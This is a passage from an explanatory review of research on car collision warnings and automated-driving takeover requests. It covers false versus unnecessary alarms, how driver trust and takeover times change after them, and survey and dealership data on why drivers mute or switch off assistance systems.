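Lees and Lee compared two systems with the same error rate but different kinds of error. They divided 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 into four groups of 16. One group had only accurate warnings and another had none. The other two groups each used one of the systems, in which 29% of alarms were accurate. One system was prone to unnecessary alarms and the other to false ones. Half of each group also had to find matching phrases on a touch-screen while driving.

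All the drivers met the same 17 events in a 27-minute drive at 35 mph. Twelve needed no action from the driver, for example when an oversized vehicle edged into the driver's lane and moved back. Four began in a similar way but became dangerous, as when the oversized vehicle returned and cut the driver off. In the last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

The system with unnecessary alarms gave a warning at each of the 12 harmless events. The false alarms sounded 100 metres (about six seconds at that speed) before or after these events, so they seemed random. Both systems also warned of the five dangerous events.

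Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 12 km/h. After false alarms, they braked 35% of the time and slowed by less than 1 km/h. Part of this difference is due to the traffic rather than trust in the alarms, because unnecessary alarms occurred when a vehicle was edging into the lane, which is a reason to brake even without an alarm. But drivers who received these alarms also braked more often than drivers in the other groups, who encountered the same vehicles without a warning.

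The four events that became dangerous are a fairer test of compliance, because all three groups with a warning system heard a true alarm about the same hazard. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one with a perfectly accurate system. Those who had received false alarms slowed down less than the other warned drivers and swerved more often, much like drivers without a warning system. Lees and Lee interpret this as a late response that left too little room to brake.

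Trust followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with false alarms. Trust in the system with false alarms was significantly lower than in the other two, which Lees and Lee regard as similarly trusted.

These results rule out the simplest form of probability matching. The 35% response rate to false alarms is close to the system's 29% accuracy, but drivers who received unnecessary alarms responded much more often, even though their system was equally inaccurate. Drivers who match probabilities must therefore consider the situation as well as the overall share of true alarms. The difference is easier to explain if drivers weigh the consequences of responding or not, because a vehicle entering the lane makes a collision more likely and braking lightly has little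 downside.

Among drivers busy with the touch-screen, all three warned groups, including the one given false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than the group without warnings. But among undistracted drivers, those with unnecessary alarms or no system reacted faster than those with accurate warnings or false alarms. Lees and Lee suggest that the accurate system may have encouraged drivers to wait for the alarm, while false alarms made drivers less willing to act on warnings.

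When the parked car pulled out at the end, neither the type of system nor distraction significantly affected any response. Drivers without a warning did about as well as the others, so this result doesn't show that the cry-wolf effect disappears in an emergency. Each driver also faced only one such event, and the experiment could detect only large effects. Collisions were too rare in all groups to show whether one system was safer.

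The unnecessary alarms may also have helped by training drivers. Drivers heard an alarm at three harmless versions of each dangerous event, so by the time a vehicle really cut them off, they had practised braking for something similar. That practice would improve their responses without increasing their trust in the system. Lees and Lee ask whether such alarms make drivers better at recognising hazards or just quicker to brake for anything.

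Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum studied the same distinction in *Cooperative warning systems* (2016), using the kind of warning that cars can give by exchanging data with each other. They found a similar difference between false and unnecessary alarms, according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the particular events in Lees and Lee's simulator.

None of these driving experiments shows how many false alarms it takes to reduce compliance. Zabyshny and Ragland (2003), in *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems*, argue that even low false alarm rates could considerably reduce trust. That is plausible if drivers remember false alarms better than uneventful motorway exits. But the experiments tested systems that were wrong far more often than the one in the earlier commuter example, where about 98% of takeover requests were true.

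### Why an understandable cause protects trust

When an unnecessary alarm has a visible cause, the driver can see that the sensors detected something real and can better predict the next alarm. A driver who gets an alarm whenever a large vehicle drifts towards the lane can learn to discount those alarms and still take others seriously. If false alarms are random, the driver can't tell which alarms to believe and trusts all of them less. Lees and Lee therefore advise designers to put more effort into eliminating false alarms than unnecessary ones.

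Experience with public hazard warnings supports the same idea. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning. Information after the event can even make them more willing to accept repeated false alarms. But Mackie also notes that warnings of hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time, so explanations can't make up for an unlimited number of false alarms.

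Breznitz's experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding a false alarm protects trust. Participants knew that the experimenter had cancelled the shock, yet they protected themselves less the next time. This may be because they had paid for protection they turned out not to need, whereas Lees and Lee's drivers lost only a little speed. Breznitz's participants also learned nothing from a cancelled shock about when a real one would come, while the drivers learned from the vehicles in the simulator which situations to watch. Understanding an alarm may protect trust only if it also helps people to predict the next one.

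How drivers respond to unnecessary alarms probably also depends on what they believe the system is for. Lees and Lee told participants that the system would detect potential threats, and a vehicle edging into the lane fits that description even if it soon moves away. They suggest that drivers may be less tolerant of unnecessary alarms from a system meant only for imminent dangers. Drivers could likewise be less tolerant of unnecessary takeover requests, which tell them to act and not merely to be careful.

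A visible cause can also make a mistake more obvious. Lees and Lee discuss research on "easy errors", in which people lost trust in an aid after it failed at a task they found easy, even if it outperformed them on harder ones. A driver who sees a row of signs lying on the verge understands what triggered the takeover warning, but may also wonder why the system didn't detect that the road was clear. Lees and Lee warn that more complex, adaptive software could also reduce trust if it makes fewer errors overall but a larger share of them are easy ones.

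The protection may also wear off. Lees and Lee's drivers received 12 unnecessary alarms in less than half an hour, so the experiment did not test how they would respond over long-term use. Lees and Lee cite the US government field test as a reason to expect that drivers will come to find such alarms annoying. A driver who understands why an alarm sounds at the same junction every day may stop responding to it for that reason.

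Finally, a driver who isn't watching the road may miss the cause of an alarm altogether. Distraction did not significantly change trust in Lees and Lee's experiment, but their touch-screen task drew about 25 short glances a minute, so drivers looked back at the road just as often and could still see what had triggered an alarm. A Level 3 driver may not have looked up for ten minutes. If a van swerves towards the car and away again before the driver looks up, a takeover request with an understandable cause will seem false.

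## Experiments with false and unnecessary takeover requests

Few experiments have tested false takeover requests, and they show a weaker cry-wolf effect than experiments with collision warnings do. Drivers trusted a car that sometimes asked them to take over for no reason almost as much as one that never did, and a false request did not measurably slow their next takeover. Failing to issue a needed request did far more damage. A cry-wolf effect may occur when the car only asks the driver to watch the road, but the evidence comes from very small groups of drivers.

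### How trust changes over repeated requests

Even a justified takeover request can lower trust, because it shows the driver that the automation has limits. Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, tested 80 German and Chinese drivers in a simulator and found that the requests lowered trust only temporarily. Both groups trusted the system more after the drive than before it. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that the first request strongly reduced trust, which then rose until the eighth request.

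Hergeth and colleagues also found that drivers' trust ratings were unrelated to their behaviour. A driver may therefore respond slowly to the next request even after their rating has recovered, or quickly despite a low rating.

Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust twelve times in one session. Thirty-one people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway. They all received one takeover request early on and another at the end. For 16 of them the car also malfunctioned in between and went into a safe mode. A second experiment, with 47 people, had malfunctions but no takeover requests. Some participants learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and practised a malfunction. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

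| Event | Before | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Second request, no earlier malfunction (15) | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second request, after a malfunction (16) | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Malfunction, first experiment (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, unprepared (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, prepared (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

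Trust recovered fully after the first request but not after the second. This could mean that the effects of repeated requests add up, although trust kept rising over eight requests in Hergeth and colleagues' experiment. Kraus and colleagues' drive also ended soon after the second request, which left little time for trust to recover, and the last questionnaire had seven questions where the previous one had five. But the change in the questionnaire can't explain the immediate drop. Among drivers who had not had a malfunction, trust fell by 0.60 points at the second request, twice as much as at the first.

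The requests in these two experiments reflected real limits of the automation, so a drop in trust after a false request doesn't prove that its falseness caused the drop. An experiment has to compare false requests with justified ones to show that.

### Trust after false alarms and after misses

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022) compared justified, false and missed takeover requests in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, a University of Michigan study. They analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris in a desktop simulator of a Level 3 car. One group received eight justified requests, for hazards such as a deer, a cyclist or roadworks. In another group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false. In the last group, the car failed to issue a request at four hazards that required one. Every 25 seconds, the students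 rated their trust in the car on a scale from 0 to 10.

Average trust was 7.97 with justified requests only, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. Trust was significantly lower with misses than in either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers then trained software to recognise distrust from heart rate, sweating and eye movements. They left out the false alarm group because false alarms had not significantly reduced trust.

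The question measured trust in the car rather than in its requests, so it may have hidden part of the effect. A driver who takes over on an empty road may conclude that the car could have carried on by itself. That would lower the driver's trust in the next request but not in the automated driving. A miss damages trust in both, because the car was about to hit something and gave no warning. Separate questions about the driving and the requests would show whether drivers make this distinction.

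Averages also conceal how much drivers differ. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used the same design and probably the same recordings, since both papers started with 74 students of the same average age. They kept 70 and sorted them into three profiles with a clustering algorithm:

- The 31 believers started with moderate trust, which tended to rise during the drive. It averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.
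- The 23 oscillators started with the most trust, but their ratings swung up and down with the latest event. They averaged 0.61.
- The 16 disbelievers started with little trust, which stayed low or fell further. They averaged 0.45.

If oscillators exist outside this sample, the timing of false alarms should matter most for them. A false request one evening could affect how they respond the next morning, while a believer might hardly remember it. But the algorithm had to produce three groups, even if trust varied smoothly from person to person. It also used the car's performance as an input, so some drivers may have been classed as disbelievers because their car missed hazards.

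The evidence that personality explains the profiles is weak too. Avetisyan and colleagues report a significant difference in agreeableness (p = 0.033), but the test statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. On a single question, disbelievers were more likely than other participants to say they find fault with people.

### The takeover after an error

How drivers respond to the next request matters more for safety. Chen and Liu (2025) timed those responses in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, apparently the most recent direct test. Sixty drivers aged 20 to 30 each made six 18-minute drives in a simulator over two sessions. A takeover request consisted of a flashing message and a female voice, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle. Half of the drivers also searched a tablet for a single Q among 99 Os.

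Each drive contained 15 events, about one a minute, in which the road was either blocked or clear. The car classified 93, 80 or 60% of them correctly, making one, three or six errors per drive. In three of the drives all the errors were false alarms, and in the other three they were all misses. Each driver therefore experienced ten false alarms and ten misses in total.

After a false alarm, drivers in Chen and Liu's experiment responded to the next takeover event 0.14 seconds faster on average, but this difference was not significant. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 0.44 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower. This makes a large average delay unlikely under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out longer delays for a few drivers or after many more false alarms.

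Misses had the opposite effect, slowing the next takeover by 0.41 seconds. Drivers also trusted the system less when its errors were misses than when they were false alarms. The tablet task lowered trust at 80% and 60% reliability, perhaps because drivers who were looking away depended more on the warnings. After several errors, accurate warnings restored some trust, but never to the level of the most reliable system.

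The slower takeover after a miss doesn't quite fit the distinction between compliance and reliance. Drivers who no longer trust the car to warn them should watch the road more and be better prepared for the next request. Chen and Liu interpret the delay as impaired readiness. Drivers may instead have come to doubt the requests as well and checked the road before obeying, which would be a kind of cry-wolf effect caused by a miss rather than a false alarm. Takeover times alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but recordings of where drivers looked could.

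Misses were especially harmful when the car was usually right, because drivers then had little reason to look up from a tablet. On average, takeover times were 0.65 seconds longer after misses than after hits, but the difference was 1.57 seconds (6.09 against 4.52 seconds) when drivers were using the tablet and the system was 93% reliable.

Chen and Liu's reliability figures give the share of events the car classified correctly, including stretches of clear road where it correctly issued no request, so they are not positive predictive values. In the drive with 60% reliability and false alarms, drivers received six false requests and at most nine true ones, so no more than 60% of the requests were true. Even so, the false alarms did not slow drivers' responses in the way a simple cry-wolf effect would predict.

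### Where drivers look after a groundless request

DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden observed drivers on a test track in a real car that a safety driver was secretly steering with a joystick. After several uneventful laps, the drivers received a takeover request, which was groundless for some and explained by a sensor malfunction for the others.

After the groundless request, drivers spent about 44% of their time looking at the traffic and the controls, up from 35% before. The researchers averaged this over ten minutes, so it was more than a brief glance to find out what had happened. Drivers spent correspondingly less time on e-mails or books. DEKRA describes this as a loss of comfort, because doing something else is the main attraction of a Level 3 car.

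The explained request had almost the same effect on gaze, which suggests that the takeover request itself, not its groundlessness, made drivers more watchful. Trust in the system's reliability fell overall, but no further after the groundless request than after the explained one. With 49 people in two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in trust. Heart rate variability, a measure of stress, also differed very little between the groups.

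The two requests may have seemed more alike to the drivers than their labels suggest. Neither group could see a danger on the road, and drivers who read "sensor malfunction" could not check whether it was true. The experiment therefore compared an unexplained request with an explained one, but not a false request with a visibly necessary one.

Looking up more often did not prevent late or missed takeovers when the car later drifted into the oncoming lane without a warning. Six people took over slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 took over too late or did not react at all. Most didn't recognise the slow drift as dangerous. The time spent watching the traffic and controls rose further, to 54%, only after this error.

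Explaining a takeover request can also reduce trust. *Why do I have to drive now?* describes a simulator experiment in which 40 people experienced three takeovers whose causes varied in how obvious they were. Half of them received an explanation for the request. Trust fell in this group after a takeover at roadworks, but did not change among those who received no explanations. Perhaps the explanation drew attention to the car's inability to handle something a human driver finds easy.

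An experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited in Ayoub and colleagues' 2021 paper, found that internal errors, such as a faulty sensor, reduced trust more than external problems, such as roadblocks. A carmaker may therefore lose more trust when its car requests a takeover because of a sensor fault than when it does so because of visible roadworks, even if both requests are justified.

### Requests to monitor the road

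A car can also ask the driver to watch the road without handing over control. These monitoring requests are more like Lees and Lee's unnecessary alarms than false ones, because the driver can see why the car issued them. They are also much easier to ignore than a takeover request, since the automation keeps driving.

*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the zebra-crossing experiment whose videos Zhang, Lu and colleagues analysed. The 41 drivers heard each monitoring request 12 seconds before the crossing. Any takeover request came seven seconds later, which left five seconds to brake. A parked truck or a bus stop hid the pedestrians until then, so drivers who looked up could not tell whether they would have to act.

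Although most of the monitoring requests were not followed by a need to take over, drivers preferred this system to one that issued only takeover requests. They reported less workload and more trust. When they had to take over, they responded faster and stopped with more time to spare. Over one session, then, the benefit of early warnings outweighed the annoyance of unnecessary ones.

The videos showed the signs of a cry-wolf effect described earlier. Every driver looked up, but those who had not yet had to take over prepared their hands and feet less often. This is to be expected if drivers save effort where they can, because looking up takes almost no effort, while preparing the hands can mean putting the tablet away.

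The groups were so small that chance could explain part of this. If experience had no influence, a difference between the groups at least as large as the one at the third request, and in the same direction, would arise about one time in four for hands and one time in 70 for feet. Only the result for feet is hard to attribute to chance, and it comes from eight people and is one of several comparisons.

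Some drivers also complied less fully than the figures for looking up suggest. After one or two monitoring requests without a critical event, a few kept playing their game for a moment before looking up. Others glanced at the road and returned to the game before the car had dismissed the request. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' main measure of visual compliance counted any glance, however short, so it could not detect this decline.

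Less preparation could delay braking in an emergency. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot hovering over the brake began braking after 1.20 seconds on average, compared with 2.00 seconds for those whose feet were far from the pedals. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in the extra 0.80 seconds. But preparation may not account for the whole difference, because the experimenters did not decide who prepared, and people who prepare may be naturally quicker.

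In a final drive, Lu and colleagues left out the takeover request even though the monitoring request had sounded and pedestrians were crossing. Drivers responded later than they had with both signals, and some didn't respond. Drivers who look up after a monitoring request may still wait for a takeover request before acting. Lu and colleagues also cite a study by Tijerina and colleagues (2017) that did find a cry-wolf effect when a car frequently signaled uncertainty but drivers had no need to respond.

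### A voice that gives wrong reasons

A justified takeover request can still come with false information. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car. A small humanoid robot announced events such as roadworks, fog or a tunnel. Half of the participants heard only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the others.

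Participants with the unreliable robot took control 2.45 seconds after the spoken request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for those with the reliable one. The 0.91-second difference is more than twice the delay Chen and Liu found after a miss. The wrong information may have made drivers distrust the request, or confused them as they tried to work out what was happening. A false alarm without an explanation would cause only the distrust.

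Each participant made two drives. In the first, the robot gave its reasons at once, and drivers obeyed about equally often whether it was reliable or not. In the second, it gave reasons only if the driver asked, and drivers with the unreliable robot obeyed less often. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a difference between two kinds of voice agent, but the drives always came in this order, so compliance could also have fallen as drivers heard more mistakes.

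Drivers ignored only 9 of 240 takeover requests, although the experimenters had told them that they did not have to comply. If a driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself. Because so few requests were ignored, the experiment provides more evidence about how quickly people obey a doubtful request than about whether they obey it.

### Why the effect looks weaker than with collision warnings

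Part of the difference may come from how often the warnings were true. In the Michigan experiment, half of the requests were true, compared with 29% of the alarms in Lees and Lee's unreliable collision warning systems. A driver who weighs the consequences should obey a request with a 50% chance of being true unless they think taking over needlessly is worse than ignoring a real danger, which few drivers would.

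There are at least four other explanations, and they predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet run in full.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The sessions were too short | Responses slow down over weeks as false requests accumulate |
| Participants knew that errors would occur | Drivers who don't know lose more trust and hesitate longer after the first false request |
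| Drivers cannot safely ignore the request | They keep taking over, but wait longer when the car continues to drive safely in the meantime |
| Errors make drivers more watchful | They look up more and do less of their other task, which offsets any reluctance to respond |

Short sessions can't explain the whole difference, because the collision warning experiments were short too. Lees and Lee's drivers responded less after 12 false alarms in 27 minutes, while Chen and Liu's received ten false alarms over nearly two hours of driving, mixed with misses and correct decisions. Short sessions better explain the weak results with monitoring requests, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues could examine at most two unneeded requests in a row. They expect preparation to decline further after more unneeded requests, and they point out that people tend to behave well in experiments.

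Knowing about the errors in advance probably protected the participants' trust. In Michigan, the researchers told the false alarm group that the car could give false alarms, and Chen and Liu familiarised their drivers with both kinds of error. Kraus and colleagues found no significant drop in trust after a malfunction among drivers who knew what could cause one. These drivers had also practised the malfunction, so the experience may have helped as much as the explanation. But the Michigan students in the group with misses also knew about them in advance, and they still gave much lower ratings. Advance knowledge may help more with false alarms because they are only tiresome when drivers expect them, while a miss is still dangerous.

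The most important difference may be how soon the driver must respond. In the Michigan simulator, the automation switched off as soon as the voice said "Takeover", so nobody was driving the car while a driver waited to find out whether the request was justified. Under the United Nations regulation, the car normally keeps driving for at least ten seconds, so a sceptical driver can spend several seconds looking for a cause. Experiments in which the automation stops at once may therefore underestimate how much false alarms delay takeovers in real Level 3 cars. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same false requests and letting the automation continue for ten seconds in only one group.

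The results with monitoring requests fit this explanation, because the drivers could fail to prepare without immediate danger. Taylor and colleagues' results fit it less well, because their drivers were free to refuse and almost never did. However, those drivers may not have known that the car would avoid the obstacle without them.

The evidence that groundless requests make drivers more watchful is mixed. Drivers in DEKRA's study looked up more after a groundless request, and those in Chen and Liu's may have responded slightly faster after one. But in DEKRA's study an explained request had the same effect on gaze, and drivers watched the road most after the silent error, the kind of error that slowed the next takeover in Chen and Liu's simulator. More watching may also hide a reluctance to take over only when the danger is visible. After a sensor failure, a driver who looks up and sees an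 open road sees no reason to take over, and may wait longer than one who obeys without looking.

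## Why drivers mute, switch off or stop using a system

Car owners, unlike participants in an experiment, can turn the sound down, switch the warning off or stop using the feature, and many do. In one group of General Motors (GM) cars that beeped when they drifted out of their lane, the warning was off for 71% of driving time. Drivers are more likely to keep a warning on if it is rare, or if it vibrates the seat or steering wheel instead of beeping.

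These findings come from lane, collision and speed warnings. Drivers usually can't switch off takeover requests separately, so those who are tired of them have to stop using the automation. No one knows how many drivers have done so.

### Obeying every warning but switching off the system

Unlike the cry-wolf effect, disuse is a decision about the whole system, which a driver can make in the garage. By the time a warning sounds, the driver has already suffered the noise, and only has to decide whether to act. A driver deciding whether to keep the system on has to count the annoyance of every future warning. If N is the number of warnings in a year, a is the annoyance each one causes and B is the yearly benefit of the system, it makes sense to switch it off when

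N × a > B

A driver who obeys every warning within a second may still find that there are too many, even if none of them are false.

Drivers can get lane warnings much more often than collision alerts. For *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2016), Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues collected data remotely from 1,958 GM cars for about a year. With the systems on, the median rates per 100 miles were 37.4 lane warnings, 8.1 alerts for following too closely and 1.1 alerts for an imminent collision. At those rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 12 lane warnings a day but fewer than three imminent collision alerts a week.

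Many of those lane warnings were probably not false. The system warns when the car crosses a lane marking without a turn signal, so a driver who changes lanes on an empty road without signalling gets a warning every time. Lees and Lee would class this as an unnecessary alarm. Drivers may keep trusting the system because they understand why it warned them, but still find thousands of these warnings tiresome.

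The benefit of lane warnings also seems to be smaller. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, cite estimates that these warnings reduce lane-departure crashes by 3 to 11%, whereas collision warnings combined with automatic braking reduce rear-end crashes by up to half. Part of this gap may exist because some drivers switch lane warnings off.

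Owners may barely notice the benefit of even a useful warning. When GM drivers braked after an imminent collision alert, they began 0.11 seconds sooner with the system on its earliest setting than with it off, when the car recorded the same alerts silently. This comparison excludes drivers who took more than three seconds to brake, so it may miss the inattentive drivers whom the alert helped most. But an owner who has never narrowly avoided a crash because of an alert will judge the system mostly by its noise.

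When drivers switch warnings off, compliance can also look better than it is, because researchers can only measure responses to warnings that are left on. In the GM cars, events that met the criteria for a lane warning were 29% more frequent when the system was off. Drivers who would have received the most warnings may have been the most likely to switch them off. Alternatively, the warnings may have taught drivers who left the system on to signal and stay in their lane.

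### From tolerating a warning to giving it up

Many drivers put up with warnings they dislike. In a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers, 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, but a majority considered assistance systems useful, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026).

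A driver who wants some relief from a warning can mute its sound. Cox and colleagues checked 1,214 cars with a speed warning and found the visual warning on in 70% of them. Of the 763 that could also sound an alert, only 14% had the sound on. Some carmakers deliver the car with the sound off, so owners had not necessarily muted the other 86%. The manual for one Mazda model lists sound off as the factory setting, and only 2% of the Mazdas checked had the audible alert on.

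Drivers may also prefer a warning so quiet that they will miss it. In *Optimum Alert For In-Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Mohd Zaki, Abu Husain and colleagues (2026) played alerts at four levels from 65 to 80 decibels to 150 Malaysian drivers, who preferred the quietest. Drivers in Singer and colleagues' road experiment often failed to hear alerts at 65 decibels.

Some systems let the driver lower their sensitivity instead. The GM collision alert had an early, a medium and a late setting. Owners of the Chevrolet Equinox, which could only beep, used the early setting 49% of the time, compared with 72% for Cadillac owners who had chosen a vibrating seat. Drivers generally tried other settings between about 5,000 and 25,000 miles and then went back to the early one, so lowering the sensitivity doesn't always lead to disuse.

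Switching a system off for a single trip is a stronger response. In the German survey, 59% of the truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five often switched them off. Lane keeping was the least popular, with 56% turning it off, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking.

Finally, drivers stop using the feature. In the GM cars, the share of time with the lane warning off rose until about 10,000 miles, or roughly a year of driving, and then levelled out. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect such a slow change. Owners whose monthly mileage was one standard deviation above the average had over 40% greater odds of switching the lane warning off, as one would expect if the number of warnings matters.

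Drivers don't have to go through all these steps. Some switch a system off after a single bad experience, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*.

### How often drivers switch warnings off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US organisation, has measured disuse by checking the settings of cars at dealerships for service. This avoids relying on what drivers remember or admit. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, its first such study, of Hondas, found the lane warning on in only a third of the cars, while the collision warning was on in all but one. The table combines the dealership studies with the GM data.

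| Cars | Lane system off | Collision system off |
|---|---|---|
| Honda, first dealership study | About two-thirds of cars | One car |
| Nine makes, 2016 | 49% of cars | 7% of cars |
| Six makes, 2023 | 13% of cars | 4% of cars |
| GM, beeps | 71% of driving time | 17% of driving time |
| GM, seat vibration | 38% of driving time | 6% of driving time |

In every row, drivers turned off the lane system far more often than the collision system. The GM figures also suggest that vibration roughly halves disuse of lane warnings, but all the beep-only cars were Chevrolets and all those with vibrating seats were Cadillacs, so differences between their owners may explain part of the gap. Cadillac owners could choose between beeps and vibration, and they chose vibration 90% of the time, which is more convincing evidence in its favor.

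The share of systems switched off fell from 49% in 2016 to 13% in 2023, which suggests that carmakers have largely solved the problem, although they changed several things at once. In 2023, 99% of the cars could steer gently back into the lane, compared with 44% in 2016, and most makes now warned by vibrating the steering wheel. Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on sound, had the highest share of systems off. Mazda and Volvo, whose owners rarely switch the system off, made up about two-thirds of the sample. But use also rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, and stayed very high at Mazda, so the mix of makes can't explain the whole improvement.

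Many carmakers had also moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. Cox and colleagues found that systems with the switch in a menu were 15% more likely to be on. A menu makes a warning harder to turn off without making it less annoying, so a high rate of use is not proof that drivers are content.

Dealership checks also miss drivers who switch a system off for one trip at a time. Cox and colleagues counted only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts. For 254 of the Mazdas, they recorded the menu setting, but the driver could also press a button that disabled several systems until the next start. A driver who pressed it on every trip would still be counted as using those systems.

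### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Surveys can detect occasional disuse, though they depend on what people report. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off one or more of five assistance features at least some of the time.

| Feature | Drivers who turn it off at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Speed assistance | 46% |
| Lane keeping | 42% |
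| Emergency braking | 34% |
| Attention or drowsiness monitoring | 32% |
| Blind-spot monitoring | 30% |

These figures are much higher than those from the dealerships, especially for emergency braking. Part of the reason is that the survey may count a driver who turned a feature off once last winter, while a dealership check would find it on. Cars and rules also differ between the two countries, and some people may have confused one feature with another.

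Half of the drivers who turned off lane keeping said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting, but most of those who turned off speed assistance said they didn't need it. A less irritating sound would do little to persuade the second group. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* reports that, in an Australian survey, 69% of the drivers who had turned a feature off said it was annoying or distracting.

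Drivers are also poor at predicting which warnings they will tolerate, or at least at acting on those predictions. In an earlier IIHS survey, over 60% of drivers were open to keeping an audible speed warning on, compared with the 14% of cars in which it was on. Factory settings account for part of this gap. Acceptance also depended on when the alert would sound, as 80% of those surveyed would accept one at 10 mph over the limit but only 30% at 1 to 2 mph over.

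Errors may also lead drivers to reject speed warnings. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, checked three cars at each change of speed limit. The worst, an MG ZS, displayed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The two figures can differ because a car that shows the wrong limit on a short 30 mph stretch can still be right for many miles of motorway. Drivers are most likely to notice an error when the limit changes, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

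Doyle (2026) reports in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* that even the best car in Thatcham's tests got about one speed-limit change in ten wrong, and that some cars displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph. Thatcham argues that such errors lead drivers to switch the system off. That is plausible, but the tests measured the errors, not how owners responded to them.

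### Adapting to attention reminders

It is harder to get drivers to accept attention warnings because these tell them that they are doing something wrong. *Study shows drivers want their cars to stop nagging them*, an article in The Autopian, reports a survey by the market research firm AutoPacific in which nearly half of those who disliked distraction or drowsiness monitoring complained that they could not adjust its sensitivity. The article also criticises the Volvo EX30, where drivers have to turn off a heated seat on the touchscreen and are likely to get a warning for looking at it. The warning is accurate, but the driver looks away from the road only because the carmaker put the control on the touchscreen.

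In Level 2 cars, steering assistance comes with reminders to watch the road or hold the wheel. Drivers who dislike the reminders can do without the assistance, pay more attention, or learn to do just enough to stop the reminders. In 2024 IIHS published a study of 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder, so fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings. But around the time of the reminders, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than at first.

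Drivers can stay within any fixed limit on inattention and still look away often. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, treats a driver as distracted when glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A driver who looks away in short glances for nine seconds in every 30 could stay just below that limit for a whole trip.

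Some drivers avoid the reminders by using devices that companies sell to defeat them. Regulators have acted against the sellers. In 2018, for example, NHTSA told one US company to stop selling such a product for Tesla cars. A driver who uses one would not appear in any count of disabled systems, because both the assistance and its reminders are still on. Using such a device is more dangerous than switching the assistance off, since nobody may be watching the road while the car steers.

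### Switching warnings back on at every start

European law lets drivers switch off intelligent speed assistance, which warns them when they exceed the limit, but only temporarily. Cox and colleagues note that the car must switch it on again at the next start, so drivers who never want it have to switch it off on every trip. The British government will also require speed assistance on new types of vehicle, as one of 18 technologies that include distraction warnings, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies*. It announced the decision on 16 July 2026, as reported in Brake's *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life saving technology*.

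Euro NCAP's ratings also give carmakers a reason to make these systems harder to switch off. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines a "Default-ON" function as one that is on at the start of every journey and that the driver can't switch off with a single brief push of a button. Driver monitoring and emergency lane keeping must be Default-ON to score points. Carmakers must also prevent drivers from adjusting the sensitivity of driver monitoring, although many of AutoPacific's dissatisfied respondents wanted to adjust it.

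At the same time, Euro NCAP has begun to reward systems that bother drivers less. When Euro NCAP (2025) announced the changes for 2026, it acknowledged criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. The new protocols address the problem in several ways:

- **Lane keeping:** Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) gives five points for "driver acceptance", as many as for keeping the car from running off the edge of the road. Three of them go to cars that reduce or suppress steering corrections when the driver is watching the road and evidently means to leave the lane. This doesn't apply at the road edge or when there is oncoming or overtaking traffic.
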